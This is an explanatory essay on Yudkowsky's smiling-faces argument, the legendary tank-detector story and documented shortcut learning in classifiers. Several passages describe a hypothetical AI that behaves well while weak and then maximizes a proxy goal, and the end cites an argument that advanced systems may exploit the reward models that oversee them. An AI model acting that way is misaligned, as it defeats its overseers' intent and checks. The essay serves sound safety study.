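# Shortcut learning as evidence for the smiling-faces argument

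## The smiling-faces argument and the tank story

The smiling-faces argument is about what machines learn from examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, developed it between 2003 and 2008 in a dispute with Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. If people train a machine on pictures of smiling human faces so that it will recognize human happiness, the machine may learn a concept that fits every picture but differs from the one they meant. Yudkowsky's usual example is a molecule-sized smiley face. Nobody would count it as a happy person, but nothing in a collection of ordinary photographs rules it out.

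Machine-learning researchers later documented a similar-looking problem in ordinary image-recognition systems, which they call shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails when the intended feature and an accompanying cue no longer occur together. For example, a rule that classifies photographs by their background is a shortcut if its makers wanted it to use the animal in front. Researchers disagree about whether such findings support Yudkowsky's argument, partly because they disagree about what the argument claims. It doesn't separate a claim about learning from a claim about goals.

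### Hibbard's proposal and the first objections

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about a century, and much more intelligent ones soon afterwards, and asked what would make them safe. He had no faith in rules like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because rules are ambiguous, applying them takes judgement, and a super-intelligent machine might look for loopholes in them as a lawyer would. He proposed relying on learning instead. Animals learn because a few basic values, such as eating and avoiding pain, reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. A designer who chooses a learning machine's values therefore shapes what it learns, and Hibbard chose love for all humans.

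He proposed to install this value in two steps. Engineers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewards those machines and unhappiness punishes them. Hibbard saw that a machine that maximized average human happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he advised against reducing its values to a single number. But he did not consider in the column that the simple machines might learn to recognize something other than happiness.

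Yudkowsky raised that possibility on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy a value of this kind, and that the machine would seem to work properly as long as it lacked the physical means to make them. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex and not a mind. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's employer.) Hibbard argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness is associated with family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends. He compared the machine to a baby, who at first responds to warmth and milk and later develops a rich set of values about its mother.

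In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted the 2001 proposal and replaced the mannequins with smiley faces. He asked whether a powerful machine that ran on such a recognizer would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, and Yudkowsky later built an essay around the reply. Hibbard wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build recognizers more accurate than any human, and that these "will certainly not be fooled by" molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page summing up the exchange, Hibbard (2006) charged Yudkowsky with contradicting himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

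The charge is a natural one, and it depends on what the machine uses its intelligence for. In the same thread, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that nobody gives the machine its own code to review and send back if the code does the wrong thing. He wrote, "The AI *is* the code." If the code rewards whatever a trained recognizer marks as a smile, the machine uses its general intelligence to produce more of that. Hibbard's 2001 proposal makes this reply harder for him to resist, because the recognizer is developed in relatively simple machines and the designers then freeze it. It does not improve, whatever the later machine comes to understand about people. Hibbard partly gave way two days after his first email, when he rejected hard-wired recognition in favour of recognition that keeps learning, though he was not sure that the hard-wired version must fail.

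### The tank story as Yudkowsky told it

In August 2008, Yudkowsky discussed Hibbard's reply at length in his essay *Magical Categories*. He began with a story about the US Army. Understanding the story requires a few terms.

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "tank" or "no tank". In supervised learning, people label a set of examples, called the training set, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the classifier's rule by hand.

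In the story, Army researchers want a neural network (a classifier made of many simple connected units with adjustable strengths) to find camouflaged tanks. They have 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on 50 of each, and it classifies all of these correctly. It might have just memorized the 100 answers, so the researchers test it on the other 100 photographs, which they had held out of training. It gets all of these right too, which memorization can't explain. The researchers hand the network to the Pentagon, which soon returns it because it does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The network had learned to recognize the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

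The held-out test missed this because the researchers had taken all 200 photographs in the same way, so the weather matched the label in the held-out half exactly as it did in the training half. This is called a same-distribution test. The Pentagon ran a shifted test, on photographs in which the weather no longer predicted the label. The training data were also fully confounded, which means that the cue and the intended feature occurred together in every example, so a network that looked for clouds would have scored the same throughout training as one that looked for tanks.

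Yudkowsky concluded, in line with standard statistics, that success on a sample supports a prediction about further cases only if those cases come from the same process as the sample. If the context changes at all, the guarantee no longer holds, however good the earlier results were. He added that the problem can be solved in principle, but not with a patch.

### The counting argument

The essay then asks how far a training set can pin a concept down. Take a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. It has 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are

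2^65536

possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept, for this purpose, is a way of sorting all possible images into positive and negative ones. Each image can go either way, independently of the rest, so the number of concepts is

2^(2^65536).

Each new labelled example rules out half of the remaining concepts, those that put that image on the wrong side. After *n* different examples, 2^(2^65536 − *n*) concepts remain. The hundred training photographs in the tank story lower the exponent by a hundred, from a number with nearly twenty thousand digits. Reaching a single concept by elimination alone would require labelling every possible image.

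For any image not among the labelled examples, exactly half of the concepts that fit those examples count it as positive and half as negative. Labelling more of the other images doesn't change this. A learner that treated all the fitting concepts alike would therefore learn nothing about new images from its training. Learners do generalize, but only because they favour some concepts over others that fit the same examples equally well. Whatever makes a learner do this is its inductive bias. A preference for simple rules is one example. Yudkowsky concluded that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias, and that the learner's bias may not match what its user has in mind.

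The mathematics is sound and supports the first half of that conclusion, but the second half needs further support. Nearly all of the concepts in the count are noise, sorting images in patterns that no person or practical algorithm would arrive at. A learner that picked at random among the concepts that fit its hundred photographs would label about half of the next hundred wrongly, but the network in the story labelled all of them correctly. A working network's bias has therefore already excluded nearly all of the concepts counted, so their number doesn't indicate how likely the network is to go wrong. That depends on whether the few remaining rules include a plausible one that nobody intended, which the tank story was meant to show is possible.

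### Two classifications that fit the same examples

Yudkowsky made the same point with a small invented example. The training data, Dataset 1, contain three smiles labelled positive and eight other items (frowns, cats, a boat and a car) labelled negative. The machine later "grows up into a superintelligence" and is given Dataset 2, which contains eleven new items without labels. Some are of kinds that appeared in Dataset 1, but others, including galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces, are not.

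| Items | Intended classification | Rival classification |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1: three smiles | + | + |
| Dataset 1: eight frowns, cats, boat and car | − | − |
| Dataset 2: one new smile | + | + |
| Dataset 2: two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | − | − |
| Dataset 2: two molecular smiley faces | − | + |

Both classifications match the training labels perfectly, as do the other 2,046 ways of labelling eleven new items. Inspecting Dataset 1 can't establish which of the two a machine will arrive at, since that depends on how it generalizes, or which is correct, since that depends on what the people who asked for a smile detector wanted.

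Yudkowsky thinks Hibbard's word "fooled" is wrong here, because a superintelligence could certainly tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile. Telling two inputs apart is easy. Even a program that compares photographs pixel by pixel can find the difference between a tank and a forest. Hibbard needed the superintelligence to put the two kinds of smile in different categories, and nothing in a picture shows which category it belongs in. In the emails, Yudkowsky had illustrated this by reversing the tank story. In his version, the researchers wanted a detector of cloudy days, used the same photographs with the same labels, and found to their dismay that the network had learned to detect tanks. That network would look just as stupid as the one in the original story. He said that even a network the size of a planet would fail in the same way if it had the same examples.

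Hibbard gave his fullest answer three days after that email. He accepted that the question is how a machine classifies, and argued that people largely agree about classification, since otherwise they could not understand one another. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do, provided that its classifications are reinforced when people agree with them. This is a better argument than the one about being fooled, and *Magical Categories* does not entirely meet it. In a few sentences near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky replied that the machine must also learn from examples to recognize human agreement, so a machine rewarded for agreement would produce easily made objects that it classifies as similar to programmers saying yes. This reply moves the original problem back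 one step but doesn't show how serious it was. Hibbard predicted that a capable learner's bias would come to match the human one, and Yudkowsky pointed out that nothing guarantees this. They could both be right, and an argument from the number of possible concepts cannot settle whether a match is likely.

The essay gives another reason for pessimism, which concerns the labels rather than the learner. People label examples using their own judgement, but the labels record only the parts of that judgement that the examples required. Yudkowsky describes this as the "shadow" that a concept casts on the training data. His example is Terri Schiavo, the American patient whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. A machine shown any number of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody there was on life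 support and the considerations that bear on her case never affected a label. He thought "smile" was partly like this. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint, but Hibbard refused to count the molecular face as a smile because he knew what he wanted the machine to do.

The tank and Schiavo cases are different failures of training data. Anyone shown a tank on a sunny day knows the right label, and a few such photographs in the training set would have penalized the weather rule. In the Schiavo case, the labellers have not settled the answer. Documented shortcuts resemble the tank case, so they are weak evidence about concepts whose boundaries people have yet to work out. The molecular smiley face falls between the two, because people know the right label once they see the case, but somebody has to think of the case first.

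### The claim about learning and the claim about goals

So far the essay has argued that a machine trained on labelled examples may learn a concept other than the intended one. Yudkowsky describes this as the difficulty of communicating a category to a machine when no training data can fully define its boundaries. He calls overlooking this difficulty the fallacy of magical categories, which means treating a simple word such as "good" or "smile" as if it conveyed all the behaviour one hopes for.

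Near the end he sets that difficulty aside and supposes that Hibbard succeeded completely, so that the machine's concept covered every human facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and no others. The machine would still appear to work while it was weak, because pleasing its programmers would be its only way of getting smiles. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The machine would have the intended concept of a smile, but smiles would be the wrong goal, because people value them mainly as a sign of something else.

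Readers easily merge these claims because the picture of a galaxy full of smiley faces involves both. The machine has to count molecular faces as smiles, which is a failure of learning, and it has to maximize the number of smiles, which is a poor choice of goal. But the claims are independent, since a training method that always delivered the intended concept would refute the claim about learning but not the claim about goals. Shortcuts bear only on the claim about learning. A network that mistakes clouds for tanks is evidence about what networks learn from confounded photographs, not about whether happiness detectors make good values, because the Army in the story wanted a tank detector and a correct one would have served it well.

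### Whether the tank story happened

Yudkowsky called the tank story a parable "which might or might not be fact". He said he had come across several versions, sometimes told as fact, and had never traced the original. Others have since searched more thoroughly for it.

Jeff Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, traced the tank story to a 1992 paper by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, well-known critics of artificial intelligence, who introduced it as a "legend" and gave no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in almost the same words in a book that year, but without calling it a "legend". Kaufman thought someone had probably made the story up to illustrate a common pitfall. It makes listeners feel cleverer than the experts, and none of the many people who would have worked on such a project has come forward to say what happened.

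The most thorough investigation is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, who collected versions from 1992 onward and found that nearly every detail varies. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. They appear in the sunny photographs in Dreyfus's version and in the cloudy ones in Yudkowsky's. In a version that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011, the weather plays no part, and the difference comes from how someone developed two rolls of film. The error comes to light within a few hours in some versions and through a failed demonstration in front of military officers in others. No chain of citations leads to a report, a named team or a date. Branwen concludes that the story is an urban legend and, as people usually tell it, did not happen.

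The tank story does seem to have a real origin. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker described training a network to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. His account contains no follow-up test, and as far as anyone knows, nobody at the meeting could settle the question.

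Branwen connects this with work that Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall published in 1964 on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. The connection is an inference, since Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the project. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army agency funding it to classify the final reports, which kept him from publishing the results. That would explain why the rumour spread without a rebuttal. The project's preliminary studies also describe a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, so this system may have been unable to make the mistake. But secrecy weakens any argument from the lack of records, because a failed military project might have left no public trace either. Branwen answers that half a century of declassified reports and memoirs should have revealed some evidence of one. That is reasonable, but it cannot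 exclude some other forgotten project, so it seems right to conclude only that the incident probably never happened.

If the story is false, the formal part of the argument is unaffected, because the count of possible concepts is arithmetic and the two-dataset example was always invented. But the essay loses the only support it offered for its empirical premise, that a real learner trained on data which careful people had collected in good faith settled on a rule they did not intend and still passed a held-out test. The story also suggested that accuracy could fall from perfect to chance, and without it there is no reason to expect a fall that steep. Branwen recommends that people stop telling it and use real instances, several of which the same investigation lists, though he doubts that a modern image network would often fail so badly. With real instances, unlike the legend, other researchers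 can examine the photographs, retrain the network, and measure its accuracy when the cue appears without the object or the object without the cue.

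## Shortcuts found in trained classifiers

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects documented cases of classifiers that went wrong much as the tank network did in the legend, and describes them as forms of one problem. It also includes an example of the problem from outside computing, in which laboratory rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

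### The definition of a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a classifier could follow into nested sets, each lying inside the one before it:

- All possible rules, including those that do not fit even the training examples.
- Rules that fit the training examples, including any that merely memorize the answers.
- Rules that also pass a same-distribution test.
- The intended rule, which keeps working on shifted tests as well.

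A shortcut is a rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails when the distribution shifts. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer predicted the label, it did no better than guessing.

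At least three rules fit those training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The data were fully confounded, so they gave no reason to prefer the shape rule. Which rule is learned also depends on the learner. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned the position shortcut.

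Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what people intended, as in Yudkowsky's reversed tank story. The definition also leaves open which shifted test the rule has to pass, which makes real cases harder to judge. A fall in accuracy on new pictures is only a first sign, because a classifier can lose accuracy without using a shortcut if the pictures are darker or blurrier, or show animals it has never seen. Better evidence comes from finding the cue and showing that the classifier's output changes when the cue does.

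### Accuracy on unfamiliar pictures

Some of the early evidence came from testing classifiers on photographs from a different collection than the one they were trained on. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a car classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It scored 57% on ImageNet's own test pictures and 36% on those of PASCAL VOC, a smaller benchmark. PASCAL's cars may simply be harder to recognize, since a classifier trained on PASCAL scored about the same on them. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the ImageNet classifier had learned a shortcut.

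Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) controlled for more in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, a later study of wild animals that used 57,868 camera-trap pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest. Camera traps stay in one spot and take a picture when they detect motion or heat, so the background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the scene. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten of the places, then tested it on pictures taken at those ten on other days and at nine new places. The network got 19% of the pictures wrong at the familiar places and 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

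The backgrounds are an obvious possible cause of the extra errors at new places. To see how much they mattered, Beery and colleagues trained and tested a network on pictures cropped to a box around each animal, which removed most of the background. The network got 8% wrong at familiar places and 20% at new ones. The gap had shrunk from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new places. Some background remained inside the boxes, and the cameras also differed in type, lighting and angle, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gap came from a background shortcut.

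More pictures from the same places would not have solved the problem. A network trained on a quarter of the cropped training pictures got 80.6% right at new places, and one trained on all of them got 83.4% right. Moving to new places hurt performance less when networks had to find an animal than when they had to name it. Networks that only had to draw a box around each animal scored about 77% on a standard measure of detection at familiar places and 71% at new ones.

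In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) wrote that accuracy sometimes collapses when a classifier is used in a new region, which they blamed on both unfamiliar species and changed backgrounds. The 2018 pictures are still used to test for this problem. *WildIng* (2026), for example, evaluates a wildlife model on them and on pictures from the African savanna.

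The 2018 paper is also the source of a familiar example, the cow that a network cannot recognize on a beach. Its opening figure shows three photographs of cows with labels from a commercial tagging service. The service labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, none of its top five labels named an animal, and for another seaside picture the only animal label was "mammal". Geirhos and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that networks use grass to recognize cows. The figure illustrates that claim well, but three chosen photographs cannot show how often such errors occur. The error rates above come from the camera traps.

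### Hospital markings on X-rays

Researchers have identified some of the cues for chest X-rays. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks on scans from several hospital systems. As Geirhos and colleagues summarize it, a network did well on scans from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the diagnosis could be guessed reasonably well from the hospital alone.

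Geirhos and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they add that the network managed this "without learning much about pneumonia at all". A rule based only on which hospital a scan came from would do no better than chance within a single new hospital. The network did worse at a new hospital but stayed well above chance, so it must have learned something about the disease or its visible signs.

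In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) examined networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took positive scans from one collection and negative scans from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. Networks trained on such data did much worse on scans from other hospitals, and their outputs depended partly on text markers and on features near the edges of the images. Of the cases here, this is the closest to the tank story, because people assembling real data for a serious purpose produced an almost fully confounded dataset. Even so, the networks kept some of their ability on outside scans.

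### Objects on swapped backgrounds

Researchers can come closer to changing only one cue by editing photographs than by testing classifiers on animals in new places or patients in new hospitals. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

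Pasting leaves rough edges, which might confuse a network regardless of the background. Xiao and colleagues therefore made two sets of pasted pictures. In one, they put each object on a background from its own class, so a dog might appear where another dog had been. In the other, the background came from a class picked at random, so it carried no information about the label. Both sets have rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network depends on the background matching the object.

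One ImageNet-trained network correctly classified 91% of the original photographs, 70% of the objects on same-class backgrounds, and 56% of those on random backgrounds. Removing the link between background and label therefore accounted for only 14 of the 35 points lost. Without the same-class control, the whole loss would have seemed to come from backgrounds. Removing the link lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points across the networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points across those trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer categories or more training pictures explained this difference, but neither explained much of it, and they left the question open.

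Backgrounds carry a lot of information. When Xiao and colleagues removed the objects from photographs and trained networks on the backgrounds alone, the networks classified around 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. They also report that standard networks needed the background to classify about 35% of photographs correctly. They counted a photograph in this group if the network got the original right but failed once the object was pasted onto a random background. This count doesn't allow for errors caused by the pasting itself, so the true share is probably smaller.

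In the same paper, the researchers also tested the worst case by searching for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. The most misleading insect background they found did this for about half of the objects that were not insects.

Two other results are more encouraging. More accurate ImageNet networks depended less on backgrounds. And when Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, it scored 17 points higher on such pictures than an ordinarily trained network, but was less accurate on unedited photographs. The objects therefore contained information that the ordinary network had not fully used. Xiao and colleagues note that people use backgrounds too, especially when an object is blurred. Whether relying on backgrounds counts as a shortcut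 depends on what the makers wanted the classifier to do when the object and background conflict.

### The watermark on the horse pictures

One classifier trained on PASCAL VOC learned to use a watermark as a cue for horses, even though the two have no natural connection like the one between boats and a background of water. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported the case, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) made it better known. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioner's face. A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), treats "Clever Hans" behaviour in machines as the same thing as shortcut use.

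Both studies compared two classifiers. One used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarizes the small patches of an image as a list of statistics and applies a simple linear rule to the list. The other was a deep network, meaning a neural network with many layers, that had trained on ImageNet before it trained on PASCAL. On horses they were almost equal, with scores of 80.45% for Fisher vectors and 81.60% for the network. (The score is average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them.)

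The researchers then asked which parts of each picture had produced the result. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides a classifier's output among the pixels, giving each a positive or negative share, which they display as a heatmap. For a typical horse picture, the deep network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's was brightest in the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright notice. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a notice, and nobody had remarked on this when the benchmark was set up.

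The researchers also edited the pictures, which is useful because heatmaps can mislead. When they removed the notice from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognized a horse. When they added the notice to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the notice hardly affected the deep network.

The watermark and boat cases are both evidence about an older kind of classifier. To identify boats, the Fisher-vector classifier relied mainly on water in the lower part of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. The deep network still found evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline, but it used a shortcut for aeroplanes. It needed square inputs, so the researchers' software filled the margins of other pictures by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes, those margins were mostly plain blue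 sky, and the network learned to use them. Changing how the software filled the margins strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only when they grouped the heatmaps automatically.

The Fisher-vector classifier must have used more than the notice, because four-fifths of the horse pictures did not have one. The automatic grouping found other strategies, including one that detected a horse and rider and another that detected wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding event. A single classifier can evidently mix the intended feature with several shortcuts and use different ones on different pictures.

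In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, to test a tool that explains a classifier's outputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention this classifier beside their own findings in wording that suggests the fault arose by accident, and many retellings say so outright. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the 2016 paper's statement that the fault was intentional and points to a 2017 retelling that left this out. The experiment tested whether people would notice the fault, and almost all participants did after seeing the explanations. This is good evidence that such explanations are useful, but not evidence of how often networks learn to rely on snow by accident.

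### The dispute over texture

Texture is a less clear case of a shortcut than a watermark in a horse picture, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant, but for years it was among the most discussed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional networks (CNNs), then the standard kind for images. They used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 categories and showed them briefly to ten people, who clicked on the category they saw. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

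Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, leaving out answers that match neither object. It was 95.9% for people. For the networks it was far lower:

| | Answers that follow shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The researchers next made a version of ImageNet in which they repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed shape 81% of the time, so the same type of network could learn to use shape when given different examples. On unedited photographs, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 76% for the ordinary version. Training on both kinds of picture and finishing on ordinary ones raised accuracy to 77%.

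In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the conclusion that these networks depend mainly on texture. They make three objections to the design. The "texture" of an object in these pictures includes its colours and fragments of its outline. The style-transfer method spreads this texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. People answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

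Burgert and colleagues also object to making a network choose between two cues. A network might follow texture when the cues conflict, because texture is more prominent, and still manage well without it. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the shape of parts such as an ear or a wheel, which they call local shape. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures treated in these ways. The figures are accuracy on the treated pictures divided by accuracy on the untreated ones.

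| | Texture weakened | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

A ResNet-50 with basic training, similar to the one in the original study, kept most of its accuracy when texture was weak but lost most of it when local shape was gone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test made this look like a dependence on texture. A modern training recipe reduced the dependence on local shape a good deal without changing the network's design.

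The objections to the cue-conflict test are persuasive, but the new comparison has a weakness too. When the researchers measured the effects on a sample of pictures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The network may have performed better on the smoothed pictures partly because smoothing removed less of the texture than shuffling removed of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments only reduce a cue and can add artefacts, such as the edges between shuffled squares. They report that other ways of weakening each cue gave similar patterns. They also chose most of the test pictures from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which may have made the pictures easier than usual.

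According to both studies, older ImageNet networks depended more on small-scale detail than people do, and different training changes this. The studies differ on whether that detail is surface pattern or the shape of small parts. This affects whether the case counts as a shortcut, because the shape of a small part, such as an ear, is a good reason to call something a cat. The original study also didn't show the networks making mistakes in the ordinary sense, since its instructions told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. It seems safest to count texture as a real difference between networks and people, and to leave open whether it is a shortcut.

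The features a network relies on may also vary with the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same design of network on aerial and satellite pictures, it relied much more on texture, and on medical images it relied more on colour. A wheat field has no outline comparable to a cat's, so a network's makers may want it to use texture.

### Word overlap in language

Shortcuts also appear in models that handle text. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), R. Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In the standard training data, the second sentence usually follows when all its words appear in the first, so a model could do well by checking for shared words. This rule fails on a pair such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", which share their important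 words but describe different events.

McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set of such pairs. The models they tested, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, did well on the ordinary test. On the new pairs in which shared words pointed to the wrong answer, they scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, because they nearly always answered that the second sentence followed. The training data were only partly confounded, since they contained some counterexamples, but these were too rare to prevent the models from learning the shortcut.

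Geirhos and colleagues mention another language model from that period that appeared to have learned to reason. When researchers removed superficial correlations from its test data, its performance dropped to chance.

### Partial and total failures

Tests on data from the same distribution as the training data missed all of the accidental shortcuts here, just as they missed the weather rule in the tank story. The watermark shows this most clearly, because a classifier that used it and one that did not scored about one point apart on horses. The cases differ most in how much ability the classifier kept when the cue was missing or misleading, and the tank network in the legend kept none. For the cases with comparable figures, the table gives accuracy under familiar and changed conditions, along with the accuracy of random guessing.

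| Task | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and moons (Geirhos and colleagues) | high | 50% | 50% |
| Animals in whole pictures, new places (Beery and colleagues) | 81% | 59% | 7% |
| Animals in cropped pictures, new places (Beery and colleagues) | 92% | 80% | 7% |
| Objects on random backgrounds, networks trained on all of ImageNet (Xiao and colleagues) | 70–85% | 56–78% | 11% |
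| Objects on random backgrounds, networks trained on nine classes (Xiao and colleagues) | 76–91% | 54–78% | 11% |

Among the image classifiers, only the star-and-moon network failed completely, and in its training pictures position and shape always went together by design. Photographs collected for other reasons are rarely so uniform. Some animals appear against unusual backgrounds and most horse photographs have no watermark, so a network that relied only on the background or the watermark would get many training examples wrong. Of the datasets with accidental confounding, the COVID-19 scans came closest to complete confounding, but the failure was still partial.

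The language tests were different in kind, so their results can look more like total failures. A random background gives no information, and a classifier that ignored the object would fall to chance. In McCoy and colleagues' misleading pairs, the cue always points to the wrong answer, so a model that relied on it completely would score zero. A low score on these pairs shows that the model usually follows the cue when it conflicts with the meaning, but not that the model has learned nothing about the meaning. The fall to chance that Geirhos and colleagues mention is harder to explain away, because the researchers had removed the cue in that test.

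An average can also hide complete failures on particular inputs. The Fisher-vector classifier would still recognize many horses in a collection without watermarks, but it stopped recognizing the horse in the researchers' example when they erased the watermark. Such failures may be tolerable to someone who needs a classifier to be right about most pictures. They are less tolerable if the pictures it gets wrong are the ones that matter most, or if someone or something is searching for them, as Xiao and colleagues did when they looked for the worst background for each object.

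## The view that shortcuts confirm the argument

*Magical Categories* claimed that success on held-out examples does not show which concept a machine has learned. People who think shortcuts confirm the argument can point to the horse classifier and the COVID-19 networks. These systems scored well on held-out examples, but the horse classifier relied partly on copyright notices and the COVID-19 networks relied partly on text markers.

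The way researchers found these faults strengthens the case. They can only test for cues they have thought of or found with a tool, as they found the copyright notice with heatmaps. If a classifier depends on a pattern that nobody has a word for, the same tests will miss it, so the documented shortcuts may be the ones that were easiest to find. Yudkowsky also made his claim four years before deep networks took over image recognition. He deserves only part of the credit, though, because he was applying a limit on held-out tests that statisticians already knew about.

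Most researchers who document shortcuts draw no conclusions about superintelligent machines. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, treat shortcuts as a fault to detect with harder tests and reduce with better training. Such a conclusion needs another premise, that a powerful system will seek out the cases where the learned concept and the intended one disagree. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, supplies that premise. Many plans for making advanced AI safe use helper models to train or check a main system, as Hibbard's plan used a recognizer of happiness. The essay predicts that the helpers will be exploitable, and argues that the plans will fail if the main system exploits them. Its ratings of this risk, which are judgements rather than measurements, are high when a main system trains on the scores of a reward model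 (a model trained on human judgements to score outputs) and low to medium when it only imitates examples, because imitation gives it little incentive to exploit anything.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

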